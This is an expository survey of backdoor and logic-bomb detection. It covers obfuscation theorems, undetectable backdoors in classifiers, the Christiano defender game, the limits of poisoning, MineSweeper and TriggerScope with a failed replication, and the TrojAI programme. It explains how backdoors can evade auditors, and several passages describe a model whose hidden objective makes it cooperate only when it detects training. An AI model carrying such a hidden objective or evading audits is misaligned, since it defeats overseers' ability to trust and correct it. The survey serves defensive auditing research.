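In the 2012 journal version, Barak and colleagues showed that anyone given an efficient program that behaves the same as one of their example programs can recover the example's full source code. Under common assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring large numbers, the result also covers circuits with a few layers of threshold gates. A threshold gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on, much like a simple artificial neuron, so the result would still apply to shallow networks.

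None of this helps an auditor much with a real backdoor. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and it works only because one half of the program tests the other half. The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works perfectly on every program, but some obfuscator might still hide a particular backdoor very well.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient analysis of an obfuscated version can tell which of the two it was made from. The lock and its tester don't rule this out, because their secret leaks from every program with the same behaviour and so can't help anyone tell two such programs apart.

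With unlimited time, such an obfuscator can go through all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and output the first that computes the right function. In 2001 nobody knew how to build an efficient one. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave an efficient construction that is secure if certain well-studied hardness assumptions hold. It is still a theoretical tool, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as impractical.

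Indistinguishability obfuscation does not directly guarantee anything about two programs that behave differently, such as a text editor with a logic bomb and the same editor without one. But Barak and colleagues proved that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator is essentially as good as any other obfuscator, once the program has been padded to a suitable length, so if any obfuscator can hide the difference between the two editors, this one can too.

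Obfuscation can hide how a program works without hiding what it does. *Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation* (Asghar, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) proves that obfuscation which preserves a program's behaviour cannot defeat every detector that runs the program. The detector in the proof records how known programs respond to a set of inputs and recognises obfuscated versions by the same responses. The proof assumes that the detector can efficiently find inputs on which harmful and harmless programs respond differently. A logic bomb with a rare trigger violates this assumption. Malware can therefore use obfuscation to defeat analysts who read its code and a rare trigger to defeat those who run it.

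### Undetectable backdoors in classifiers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied these methods to machine learning. It describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could keep a secret key and use it to work out how to alter a few digits of any application so that the classifier approves it.

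The definition of undetectability compares two training procedures, the honest one that the client ordered and a dishonest one that also produces a backdoor key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish between the models the two procedures produce noticeably better than by guessing. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the test can use.

A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient test that only queries the model can detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions exist, every procedure for training a classifier has a dishonest counterpart that plants such a backdoor. Even someone who reads the whole model can't efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original, and seeing examples of backdoored inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones. But the construction isn't designed to hide the added component from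 someone reading the model, so an auditor with the weights might become suspicious and still be unable to trigger the backdoor.

*White-box undetectability* is much stronger, because the backdoor must stay hidden even from a test that can also use the architecture, the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this version for two narrow classes of model, both with a single hidden layer whose weights are random numbers. In one class, the hidden units compute cosines (random Fourier features), and the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. These problems also underlie much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. In the other class, the units are ReLUs, and the proof assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph. In the cosine case,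 the dishonest company runs exactly the training algorithm that the client specified on the client's data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

In a language model, by contrast, training adjusts the weights in every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues present the white-box result as a proof of concept, and leave open whether such a backdoor can be planted in a network's random starting weights and survive training. Choudhary and colleagues claim a white-box guarantee for standard pre-trained image classifiers, which compares the backdoored model with a slightly noisy copy of the clean one. They also cite earlier work that covers arbitrary networks, including language models, but relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which nobody can yet use in practice.

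### A game with a suspicious input

If inspecting a model alone can fail completely, an auditor might do better by examining it together with a particular input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats this situation as a game between an attacker and a defender.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from an agreed class. Each function answers 0 or 1.
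2. A random draw from the distribution fixes the trigger.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a small fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which it is.

The defender sees the function's full description and can run it on further random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

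The random draw in step 2 gives the defender a chance. Suppose that each function in the class returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an f that returns 1 on the trigger, then an f* that returns 1 somewhere else. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that returns 1 on some random input, together with an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it was.

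The result for a defender with unlimited computing time depends on the *VC dimension* of the class of functions, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is. For example, consider the rules "answer 1 if the number is above t, and 0 otherwise", with any threshold t. These rules can label a single number either way, but none can label the smaller of two numbers as 1 and the larger as 0, so the VC dimension is 1.

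Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to catch in this game, although they are harder to find by testing. A function from an inflexible class has to be unusual to make an exception for very few inputs, and the defender can exploit that.

The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from that sample, and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. Suppose the class of possible functions has a VC dimension of 1,000 and the backdoor alters one input in a million. A sample of about 200,000 inputs then has less than a one-in-five chance of containing an altered input, and a function learned from it errs on at most about 0.5% of inputs. By repeating this with many samples and taking a majority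 vote, the defender can reduce the chance of losing to about 1.5%. If the backdoor altered one input in a thousand, samples could contain only about 200 inputs to have the same chance of avoiding altered ones, which is too few to learn anything useful about such a flexible class.

This method is far too slow for real models. The learning algorithm in the proof takes exponential time. The VC dimension of neural networks also grows with the number of parameters, so defending a model with billions of parameters would require training many new models on enormous samples. Christiano and colleagues therefore also study efficient defenders. An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, but some classes that are hard to learn also have one.

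If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence against backdoors for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. An efficient defender can do barely better than chance at telling whether a circuit has a backdoor, even when given the one input on which the backdoor changes the output. A defender with unlimited time could easily detect the backdoor.

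Decision trees are at the opposite extreme. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives its answer at the leaf where the tests end. When all inputs are equally likely, each test splits the inputs that reach it in half, so a leaf 30 tests deep receives about one input in a billion. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to sit at such a deep leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a million gets that deep, so the defender only has to run the tree once on the suspicious input and flag it if the path is unusually long.

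Christiano and colleagues call this defence *mechanistic*, because it relies on how the function reached its answer and needs no other inputs. In an audit of a neural network it would count as instrumented execution. One of their few other examples shows how a simple version can fail. It is a logical formula that differs from a harmless one on a single input, the trigger. Yet when the input is random, every gate receives each possible combination of its own inputs at least one time in eight. Someone who watched the gates one at a time while the formula processed the trigger would notice nothing unusual. Rewriting the formula without changing its behaviour reveals a part that is active almost only on the trigger. A mechanistic defence may therefore depend on finding the right way to write the function down, which for a neural network is the unsolved problem of interpretability.

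### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

An owner who only wants a safe model may not need to know whether it had a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that runs the model on several copies of each input, adds random noise to each copy, and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the original input and the altered one get nearly the same answer. The guarantee holds for any model, even a maliciously designed one, and the defence requires only a few extra runs per input.

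However, the owner has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes to an input are. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. The method also suits images and numerical records better than text, where a trigger may be a whole phrase and "slightly different" has no obvious meaning. Averaging over nearby inputs would not remove a hidden objective that influences a model on everyday requests, because such an objective doesn't depend on altered inputs.

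In later work from 2024, Goldwasser and three co-authors dropped the reference to small changes and tried to recover correct answers by querying the suspect model. According to Christiano and colleagues, the efficient methods cover functions that are close to linear or polynomial, along with another mathematically simple class. Language models are far more complex than these functions.

Owners often retrain a model briefly on their own data, but this can leave a backdoor completely intact. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any network can be rewritten as one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function and doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method. Most owners would be suspicious of a network that didn't change when retrained, but the theorem shows that retraining can't be guaranteed to remove backdoors in general.

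### Control over training

The white-box backdoors depend on the company controlling the random numbers used in training, so the client could try to take that control away. The client would supply the random numbers, or have several parties generate them jointly, and the company would give a mathematical proof that it ran an agreed training algorithm correctly. This is possible in principle, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues add that the approach suits a client who is only buying computing power. A client who is also paying for expertise has no agreed algorithm to check the company's work against.

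Other attackers have less control than the company and may only be able to slip some wrongly labelled examples into the training data, which is known as poisoning. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker can't have a cryptographic advantage, because the network has to learn from the poisoned labels which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, poisoning can't plant it.

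Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. One rule was easy to learn and the other was based on a hard lattice problem. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together on the first rule, and both stayed at chance on the second. The argument is simple and convincing within its limits, but it assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. An auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists has no such examples, and Kaneko says explicitly that the result concerns reconstructing a backdoor's rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

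If a model acquires a hidden objective through ordinary training, there is no attacker. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for this case, in which a model cooperates while it detects signs that it is in training and stops when they are absent. They think it unlikely that training would happen to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits. A trained network could still be obfuscated in a looser sense, as the onion code of the small recurrent networks was.

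The encouraging results carry over no better. The game requires the inputs that trigger misbehaviour to be drawn at random, and nothing ensures this for such a model. Learning a fresh function for comparison is also less reassuring, because a similar learning process produced the unwanted behaviour. However, the model's developer has the training data and a record of the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks. In the circuit theorem, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the backdoored function could easily recognise the trigger.

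### What an auditor can promise

If standard cryptography is secure, no scanner can certify every clean classifier as clean, and reject every backdoored one, just by querying it. The argument against a scanner that reads the weights is weaker for a language model, because it relies either on indistinguishability obfuscation or on results for much simpler networks. Still, an auditor who receives a finished model from someone they don't trust has no theorem that would justify certifying it as clean. They can report at most which methods they used and that these found nothing.

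The theorems do not make a backdoor any more likely in a particular model. Only experiments can measure how often a detector catches backdoors that people plant by ordinary means.

The proofs are perhaps most useful as a guide to what an auditor should ask for, since each depends on the defender lacking something. Access to the inputs a model receives in use makes a mechanistic defence possible, and access to the training process may reveal what is hidden in the finished weights. Someone the auditor trusts would have to generate the random numbers for training before it starts, because the white-box backdoors stay hidden even from someone who has a list of the numbers used.

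## Searching programs for logic bombs: MineSweeper, TriggerScope and a failed replication

The cryptographic proofs describe the best an attacker could do. Logic bombs in real malware are often much simpler. Many compare the clock or an incoming message with a value written into the program. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have built tools that search for such comparisons. These tools can find triggers that no tester would guess, but they are much worse at distinguishing a logic bomb from an ordinary feature.

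### Why scans and test runs both miss it

*TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a navigation app for soldiers. The app sends the user's position to a server and displays the shortest route to the destination. After a date written into its code, it requests a long route from the server instead.

A scanner that looks for suspicious actions finds none in this app. The app needs permission to read the phone's location and use the network, and it sends the data to the destination given in its description. Test runs before the trigger date produce correct routes. Some testing tools force a program down branches it would not otherwise take, and such a tool would run the hidden code. But it would observe only another request for a route, and it could recognise the harm only if it had a specification requiring the shortest route. As Fratantonio and colleagues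 point out, a detailed specification of what an app is meant to do typically doesn't exist.

An analyst therefore has to reach the hidden code and then judge it. The first of the tools, MineSweeper, automates only the reaching.

### Solving for the trigger

*Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, a 2008 book chapter by Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, describes how analysts used to look for triggers by hand. The analysts ran the malware in a virtual machine, saw nothing, read some of the code, guessed which input to change and tried again. The chapter's tool, MineSweeper, replaces the guessing with symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for unknown inputs instead of on specific values. Moser and colleagues, who had shown how opaque constants defeat static tools, independently developed a similar method at about the same time.

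The chapter's example is a worm that gets the time from the operating system and then makes four nested comparisons. It attacks a website if the day is 9, the hour 10, the month 11 and the minute 6. A tester who set the clock at random would have to hit that one minute out of the 525,600 in a year.

MineSweeper finds that minute in a few steps:

1. The analyst names the type of input that might contain the trigger, in this case the system time. If the analyst has no idea, MineSweeper lists the inputs that the program reads and asks about each.
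2. MineSweeper runs the worm and replaces the answer to its request for the time with unknowns, which we can call *d*, *h*, *m* and *n* for the day, hour, month and minute.
3. At the first comparison, the program could go either way. MineSweeper writes down a condition for each branch, *d* = 9 and *d* ≠ 9, and passes both to a *solver*, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. Both have solutions, so both branches go on a list of paths to explore.
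4. MineSweeper continues along one path and adds a condition at each further comparison. The path to the attack ends with *d* = 9, *h* = 10, *m* = 11 and *n* = 6.
5. The solver returns these values. MineSweeper restarts the worm, intercepts its request for the time and answers that it is 10:06 on 9 November. The analyst can then watch the attack in an isolated environment.

Five paths cover all the outcomes of the four comparisons. If a later comparison contradicted an earlier one, for example by requiring *d* to be above 20 on the path where it is 9, the solver would find no solution and MineSweeper would drop the path.

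MineSweeper runs an instruction symbolically only if it involves an unknown value, and runs the rest normally. In the tests, at most about one instruction in 20,000 involved an unknown value, which kept the solver's formulas short. Packing doesn't prevent the analysis, because MineSweeper actually runs the program.

Brumley and colleagues tested MineSweeper on four real programs. It took 9 minutes to find that the NetSky email worm attacked on 26 February 2004 between 6 and 9 in the morning. For another worm, MyDoom, it took 28 minutes to find two attack dates and the date the worm stopped spreading. Both worms were packed, and the dates matched those published by the antivirus company Symantec. MineSweeper took 2 minutes on a keylogger that started recording when a window's title contained a chosen word, and 21 minutes on a website-flooding tool that obeyed commands sent over the network.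 In each case it found all the triggers that analysts already knew about, but a test on four well-studied programs is weak evidence of how often it would miss an unknown trigger.

The four programs were also easy to analyze because they contained only 2 to 14 branches that depended on the trigger. Each independent branch can double the number of paths, so 30 of them could give more than a billion. This growth is called *path explosion*. The keylogger nearly caused it, because it compared the window's title with the chosen word one character at a time, and each character added new branches. MineSweeper made very slow progress until Brumley and colleagues replaced the standard text-search function with a short summary of what it does. Loops cause a similar problem, because each extra pass is a new path.

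A malware author can also write a condition that no solver can invert. If a program compares a message with a password stored in its code, the solver returns the password. But the author can store only a cryptographic hash of the password, the output of a one-way function. The program then hashes each incoming message and compares the result with the stored hash, so the solver would have to break the hash function. MineSweeper could still skip the comparison and run the code that follows it. The analyst would then learn that the program contains an attack, but not which message starts it, or whether any message does.

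### Looking for narrow conditions

Unlike a known worm's attack on a website, the navigation app's long route isn't obviously harmful when it runs, so Fratantonio and colleagues chose to examine the condition that triggers the behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. A logic bomb has to stay inactive almost all the time, so its condition has to be narrow, and they expected few harmless apps to contain such narrow conditions.

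TriggerScope analyses Android apps without running them. It first has to work out what each condition means. The navigation app's source code clearly compares today's date with a fixed one, but the compiled code only tests whether a number is zero. TriggerScope uses symbolic execution to trace where that number came from, and reconstructs the comparison as "now is after 22 December 2016".

TriggerScope then works out which code each condition controls. Suppose *p* stands for "the date has passed" and *q* for whatever must be true for the app to reach the date check. The code that displays the route runs if *p* and *q* are both true, or if *q* is true and *p* is false. This simplifies to *q*, so the display doesn't depend on the date, and TriggerScope removes the false connection between the date check and the display code.

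It then marks a condition as suspicious if it compares the current time with a constant, the phone's location with fixed bounds, or a text message with a fixed pattern. It flags the app if such a condition controls a sensitive operation, a very broad category including everything that requires an Android permission or touches the file system. A last filter removes obviously harmless patterns, such as checking whether a date has been set.

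Fratantonio and colleagues ran TriggerScope on 9,582 apps from the Google Play store that used the time, the location or text messages. It finished about 9,300 of them within an hour each and flagged 35, a false-positive rate of 0.38%. They also tested it on 14 malicious apps with known logic bombs. Outside contractors had written 11 of these for the test, to resemble state-sponsored malware. TriggerScope flagged all 14, and the three existing tools the researchers tried did much worse.

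| Tool | What it looks for | Harmless apps flagged | Apps with logic bombs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin | Dangerous combinations of permissions | 6.38% | 8 of 14 |
| DroidAPIMiner | Similarity to known malware in the system functions used | 0% | 11 of 14 |
| FlowDroid | Sensitive data leaving the app | 69.23% | 2 of 9 |
| TriggerScope | Narrow conditions that control sensitive operations | 0.38% | 0 of 14 |

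The comparison is a little unfair to the older tools. FlowDroid was never meant to detect malware, and DroidAPIMiner had only a handful of examples to learn from. The perfect detection rate is also based on only 14 apps, and a tool that missed one logic bomb in ten would still catch all 14 nearly a quarter of the time. To look for missed bombs in the store apps, Fratantonio and colleagues spent about ten minutes on each of 20 apps in which TriggerScope had found nothing suspicious. They found none, but if logic bombs are rare, 20 random apps would probably contain none.

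Two of the 35 flagged store apps contained backdoors that nobody had reported before. One of them, RemoteLock, lets owners unlock their phone by sending it a keyword of their choice. TriggerScope found that the app also compared each message with a long string fixed in its code. Fratantonio and colleagues sent that string to a locked phone, and the phone unlocked. The other app, MyRemotePhone, replied with the phone's exact location to anyone who sent a message containing two fixed words. The 0.38% false positive rate counts both apps as false positives, so it is slightly too high.

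### The replication

Samhi and Bartel (2021) tried to reproduce these results in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*. TriggerScope was not publicly available, so they wrote their own version, TSOpen, from the published description. The original researchers read the replication paper and saw no significant problem with TSOpen's design.

TSOpen finished analysing about 406,000 of 508,122 apps and flagged 99,651. To decide which alarms were false, Samhi and Bartel used VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. They put the false-positive rate between 17.2% and 24.6%, depending on how many engines had to classify an app as malicious. Even if every flagged app that at least one engine classified as malicious counts as a correct detection, about 70% of the alarms were false. They concluded that the method was unsuitable for finding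 logic bombs automatically.

The original list of harmless store apps had been lost, so they also built a new set of 11,338 with the same mix. TSOpen flagged 3,099 of them, which they report as 27.3%. But TSOpen finished analysing only 7,297 apps, and the original paper's rate counts only apps whose analysis finished. Calculated the same way, the new rate is 42%, more than a hundred times the original.

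| Stage of the analysis | TriggerScope | TSOpen |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis finished | 9,518 | 7,297 |
| Contains a suspicious condition | 462 (4.9%) | 4,824 (66%) |
| The condition controls a sensitive operation | 117 (1.2%) | 3,636 (50%) |
| Still flagged after the last filter | 35 (0.4%) | 3,099 (42%) |

(The TriggerScope column counts an app more than once if it uses more than one kind of input.)

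Samhi and Bartel varied TSOpen's settings to see what could explain the gap. Longer or shorter time limits, older apps and different ways of mapping the program made little difference. They matched the original rate by cutting more than 90% of their list of 12,755 sensitive operations, but TSOpen then missed 70% to 95% of a set of malicious apps, up from 46%. They counted every malicious app TSOpen didn't flag as a miss, whether or not it contained a logic bomb. Ignoring all code outside the app's own package also brought the rate down to 0.3%, but this excludes more than 93% of the code in some apps, and an attacker could avoid detection just by renaming a package.

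They suspect that the original tool used an unpublished filter for common software libraries, and that the two lists of sensitive operations differed. The stage-by-stage figures suggest that the list is not the main cause. Most of the gap appears at the first step, before either tool used its list, when TSOpen found a suspicious condition in 66% of apps and TriggerScope in 4.9%. In one of TSOpen's false alarms, a card-scanning library keeps trying to open the camera until a time limit runs out, and TSOpen treated this as a suspicious time check. Fratantonio and colleagues describe labelling each reading of the clock so that TriggerScope could distinguish such checks from checks against fixed dates. The two tools may therefore have classified time conditions differently, which would matter because over 95% of TSOpen's alarms on these apps concerned time. The original team could not run their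 tool on the new apps, so nobody has confirmed the cause.

TSOpen was still useful to someone who already suspected an app. In 200 apps that Samhi and Bartel examined by hand, its reports led them to the malicious code in less than two minutes on average.

### When rarity explains the false alarms

A second study from 2021 seems even more damaging to TriggerScope. In *Difuzer*, Samhi, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced a tool that learns what conditions look like in apps no antivirus engine has flagged, and reports conditions that deviate. They ran it on 10,000 malicious apps, examined 102 of the apps it flagged, and confirmed a logic bomb in 30. A reimplemented TriggerScope flagged 37 of the same 102 apps, and 35 of these alarms were false, which Samhi and colleagues call a false-positive rate of 94.6%.

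It is in fact the share of alarms that are false, so it is not comparable with TriggerScope's 0.38%, which is the share of apps without a logic bomb that raise an alarm. If 5 of 10,000 apps contain a logic bomb, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.38% raises about 38 false alarms and at most 5 correct ones, so at least 88% of its alarms are false. If half of the apps contained a logic bomb and the detector caught them all, only 0.4% of its alarms would be false at the same rate.

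Another test in the Difuzer study shows this effect in real data. The reimplemented TriggerScope flagged 149 of the 10,000 malicious apps. Samhi and colleagues checked 102 of these and found 97 false alarms, where the flagged condition did not guard the malicious code. If the rest were similar, there were about 142 false alarms in total, a false-positive rate of roughly 1.4%. So 95% of a detector's alarms can be false even when its false-positive rate is not very far from the one Fratantonio and colleagues reported.

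However, 30 of those 102 apps contained a logic bomb, so rarity does not explain why 35 of the 37 alarms were false. The reimplementation found only 2 of the 30. Samhi and colleagues attribute such misses to TriggerScope looking only for conditions involving time, location or text messages, since many of the bombs checked other things, such as whether the phone was an emulator. At least 7 of the 72 apps without a confirmed bomb must also have set off false alarms, a rate of at least about 10%. But Difuzer had selected these apps for their unusual conditions, so they were a harder test than a random sample.

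The gap between 0.38% and 42% must be due to the apps or to details of the tools, not to the rarity of logic bombs. Both figures come from apps that the researchers assumed to be harmless, so the number of real bombs doesn't affect either.

### What a condition cannot show

Both TriggerScope papers describe apps that check narrow conditions for harmless reasons. One displays a welcome message when the user is at Yamagata station in Japan. Others stop working when a trial period ends, or look for codes that a bank sends by text message. Samhi and Bartel published a collection of 34 malicious apps with logic bombs and 34 harmless apps with similar triggers.

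Some car trackers respond to a fixed text-message command, and Samhi and Bartel consider them legitimate. MyRemotePhone, an app advertised as a way for owners to find their phones, also responds to a fixed command, but Fratantonio and colleagues treated its reply as a backdoor because it answered anyone who sent the command. Other apps they examined did the same thing more safely by checking who had sent the message. The trigger condition is equally narrow in an acceptable tracker and a backdoor, so to tell them apart an analyst has to know who is supposed to be able to locate the phone.

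Difuzer tries to do without this knowledge by treating anything unusual as suspicious. That narrowed the search considerably, but 72 of the 102 flagged apps that Samhi and colleagues examined had no confirmed logic bomb, even though all 102 were malware. For the navigation app, by contrast, a one-sentence specification would be enough. If the app is supposed to show the shortest route, a tester who has reached the hidden code can calculate that route and compare it with the one the app shows.

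### Conditions in a language model

MineSweeper's method transfers badly to language models. It was fast because almost none of a program's instructions depended on the unknown input. If an auditor treats one token of a prompt as unknown, nearly every activation the model computes from that position onwards depends on it. Each ReLU unit also acts as a branch, since its output is either zero or positive, and 1,000 units that vary independently have about 10^301 combinations. Many current models use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, which removes these branches but makes the solver's formulas harder.

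MineSweeper also takes its search targets from the program's branches, because each branch leads to code that it can visit. A neural network has no separate block of code for the harmful behaviour, so the auditor has to specify an output to search for, as in trigger inversion, and may not know what the harmful output would be.

TriggerScope's search for narrow conditions seems easier to transfer, since an auditor could look for features inside the model that are active on very few inputs. But a language model's normal behaviour also depends on many conditions. It answers in Finnish when the user writes in Finnish, refuses certain requests, and plays a customer-service agent when instructed to. A feature that responds only to Yamagata station may just be part of the model's ordinary representation of Japan. Training can also produce *natural trojans*, which are triggers that nobody planted.

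The problem of rare bombs therefore arises within a single model. An auditor who examined a million features with a false-positive rate of 0.38% would get about 3,800 false alarms. Checking them at two minutes each, as in Samhi and Bartel's manual checks, would take about three working weeks. Each check would probably take longer than that, because the auditor of a network can't read the code behind a condition as an app analyst can.

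Auditors of language models have one advantage over app stores, because some developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave. But these descriptions are in prose, and a rule such as "refuse dangerous requests" does not determine the right answer to every prompt the way "show the shortest route" does. The descriptions can still settle clear cases. A model that writes insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a particular company violates any reasonable description, however rare the trigger. But if a model refuses to discuss one company's products, the cause could be a backdoor or an instruction from a business customer that competes with that company. The auditor can distinguish the two only by seeing the instructions the model received, just as an analyst judging a phone tracker needs to know who may use it.

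A written description is also the only one of these aids that helps when a hidden objective has no trigger, because the auditor can compare the description with the model's everyday answers.

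## The TrojAI programme: looking for backdoors in neural networks

Samhi and colleagues tested their tools on existing apps, which contained an unknown number of logic bombs. Researchers who study neural networks can avoid this problem by planting backdoors in some models and leaving others clean. A US government programme called TrojAI did this with more than 19,000 models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in February 2019, and work began the next year. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report.

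### Blind tests on manufactured models

TrojAI assumed a buyer who receives a finished model from an outside supplier and never sees the training data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with backdoors, and organised them into rounds that each covered one task. The early rounds covered image classification, and later ones covered text analysis, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and finally large language models.

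In each round, research teams received labelled models for developing a detector. They submitted the detector as a sealed software package, and NIST ran it on models the teams had never seen, using machines with no network access. This stopped the teams from finding backdoors by studying the models' outputs by hand.

In a typical early backdoor, a coloured polygon on a traffic sign made the model classify the sign as a different one. Some triggers worked only on one type of sign, or only in one position or colour, while others tinted the whole image. In an object-detection round, a patch could make a model miss one zebra while still detecting the others in the herd.

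NIST came to score detectors mainly by *ROC-AUC*, the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on how common backdoors are, so a high score doesn't show what share of alarms would be false in practice. This matters because backdoored models seem to be much rarer in the real world than in the tests. Reese and colleagues report that researchers found no coordinated attack when they ran TrojAI methods on models from public repositories.

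### Statistics of the weights

TrojAI teams relied mainly on two methods. *Weight analysis* is a form of weight-only inspection and has three steps:

1. For each layer of a model, the detector computes summary statistics of the weights, such as the smallest and largest values, the mean, the spread, and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
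2. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, learns from the labelled models which combinations of statistics go with a backdoor.
3. The detector computes the same statistics for an unknown model, and the classifier estimates the probability of a backdoor. The model never processes an input.

The statistics must not depend on the order of the neurons. Anyone can swap two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes, just as virus writers could rearrange their code and add jumps. Some teams therefore used statistics that ignore order, and others sorted the weights first.

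One team's detector had these results in seven consecutive rounds. The times are for all the models in a round.

| Task | ROC-AUC | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 34 hours |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 50 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 17 minutes |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 12 minutes |
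| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 9 minutes |

Most of these scores are high for a method that takes minutes, but they are hard to predict. The same approach scored 0.99 on two of the malware rounds and 0.72 on the third.

Accuracy also fell as models grew, even when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor in a small model requires large changes to individual weights, whereas in a large model many tiny changes can add up to the same effect. Larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled examples. The models differed in architecture as well as size, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size.

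Weight analysis is easier if the analyst has a clean version of the same model. In later rounds, NIST planted backdoors in existing pre-trained models. This changed the weights only slightly, and an analyst can find the changes by subtracting the original weights. The method would suit checking a modified copy of a well-known public model, but not a newly trained model, which has no original to compare it with.

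Weight analysis is static but has little in common with reading source code. It gives the probability that a model has a backdoor, but no information about the trigger or its effect. It resembles the classifier that Tofighi-Shirazi and Elbaz-Vincent trained to recognise opaque predicates, which did poorly on obfuscation that differed from its training examples.

### Working backwards to the trigger

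The other main method, trigger inversion, looks for an input change that produces the suspected behaviour. The best-known version is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. Suppose an analyst suspects that some small patch makes a model assign every image to class *t*. The patch consists of a pattern Δ, which specifies its colours, and a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it). Applying the patch to an image *x* gives

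x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Neural Cleanse looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

Σ loss(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

where the sum runs over a set of clean images. The loss is high when the model *f* does not assign the patched image to class *t*. The second term is the total size of the mask, and λ determines how heavily size counts. Pixel values can vary continuously, so the analyst can calculate from the weights which small change to each pixel would reduce the total, make that change and repeat.

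A large enough patch can make the model predict any class, since it could cover a stop sign with a picture of a speed limit sign. The analyst therefore repeats the search for every class and compares the patch sizes. If the patches for nine classes cover about 100 pixels each and the patch for the tenth covers 8, the tenth class is probably the target of a backdoor.

Unlike MineSweeper's solver, this search is only approximate, so it may get stuck or find a patch that looks nothing like the attacker's. It also assumes that the trigger is small, which isn't true of a colour filter that changes every pixel. A search over mixed images may also miss a trigger that works only on one class of image. Checking every pair of original and target classes in a model with 20 classes takes 380 searches instead of 20.

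Unlike weight analysis, trigger inversion produces evidence that a person can examine, although the recovered patches often look like noise. One TrojAI team used an image generator to make the patches more recognisable and entered the results in a competition where 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. From this team's images, 92% recognised a clownfish, but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture.

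Text is harder to search than images because it consists of separate tokens, which can't be changed gradually the way a pixel's colour can. Some methods get around this by searching over blends of words, such as 60% of one and 40% of another, then converting the best blend into real words. PICCOLO, a method from the TrojAI programme, used a word representation that allows this kind of gradual search. However, a blend may activate the backdoor even when none of its words does.

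Language models add another difficulty because they have no short list of classes to try as targets. A sentiment classifier may have only two possible outputs, but a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token responses.

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as models grew larger in the later rounds. Trigger inversion takes much more computation than weight analysis, because each search runs the model many times. Weight analysis worked best on small models when many similar labelled models were available.

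### Triggers that nobody planted

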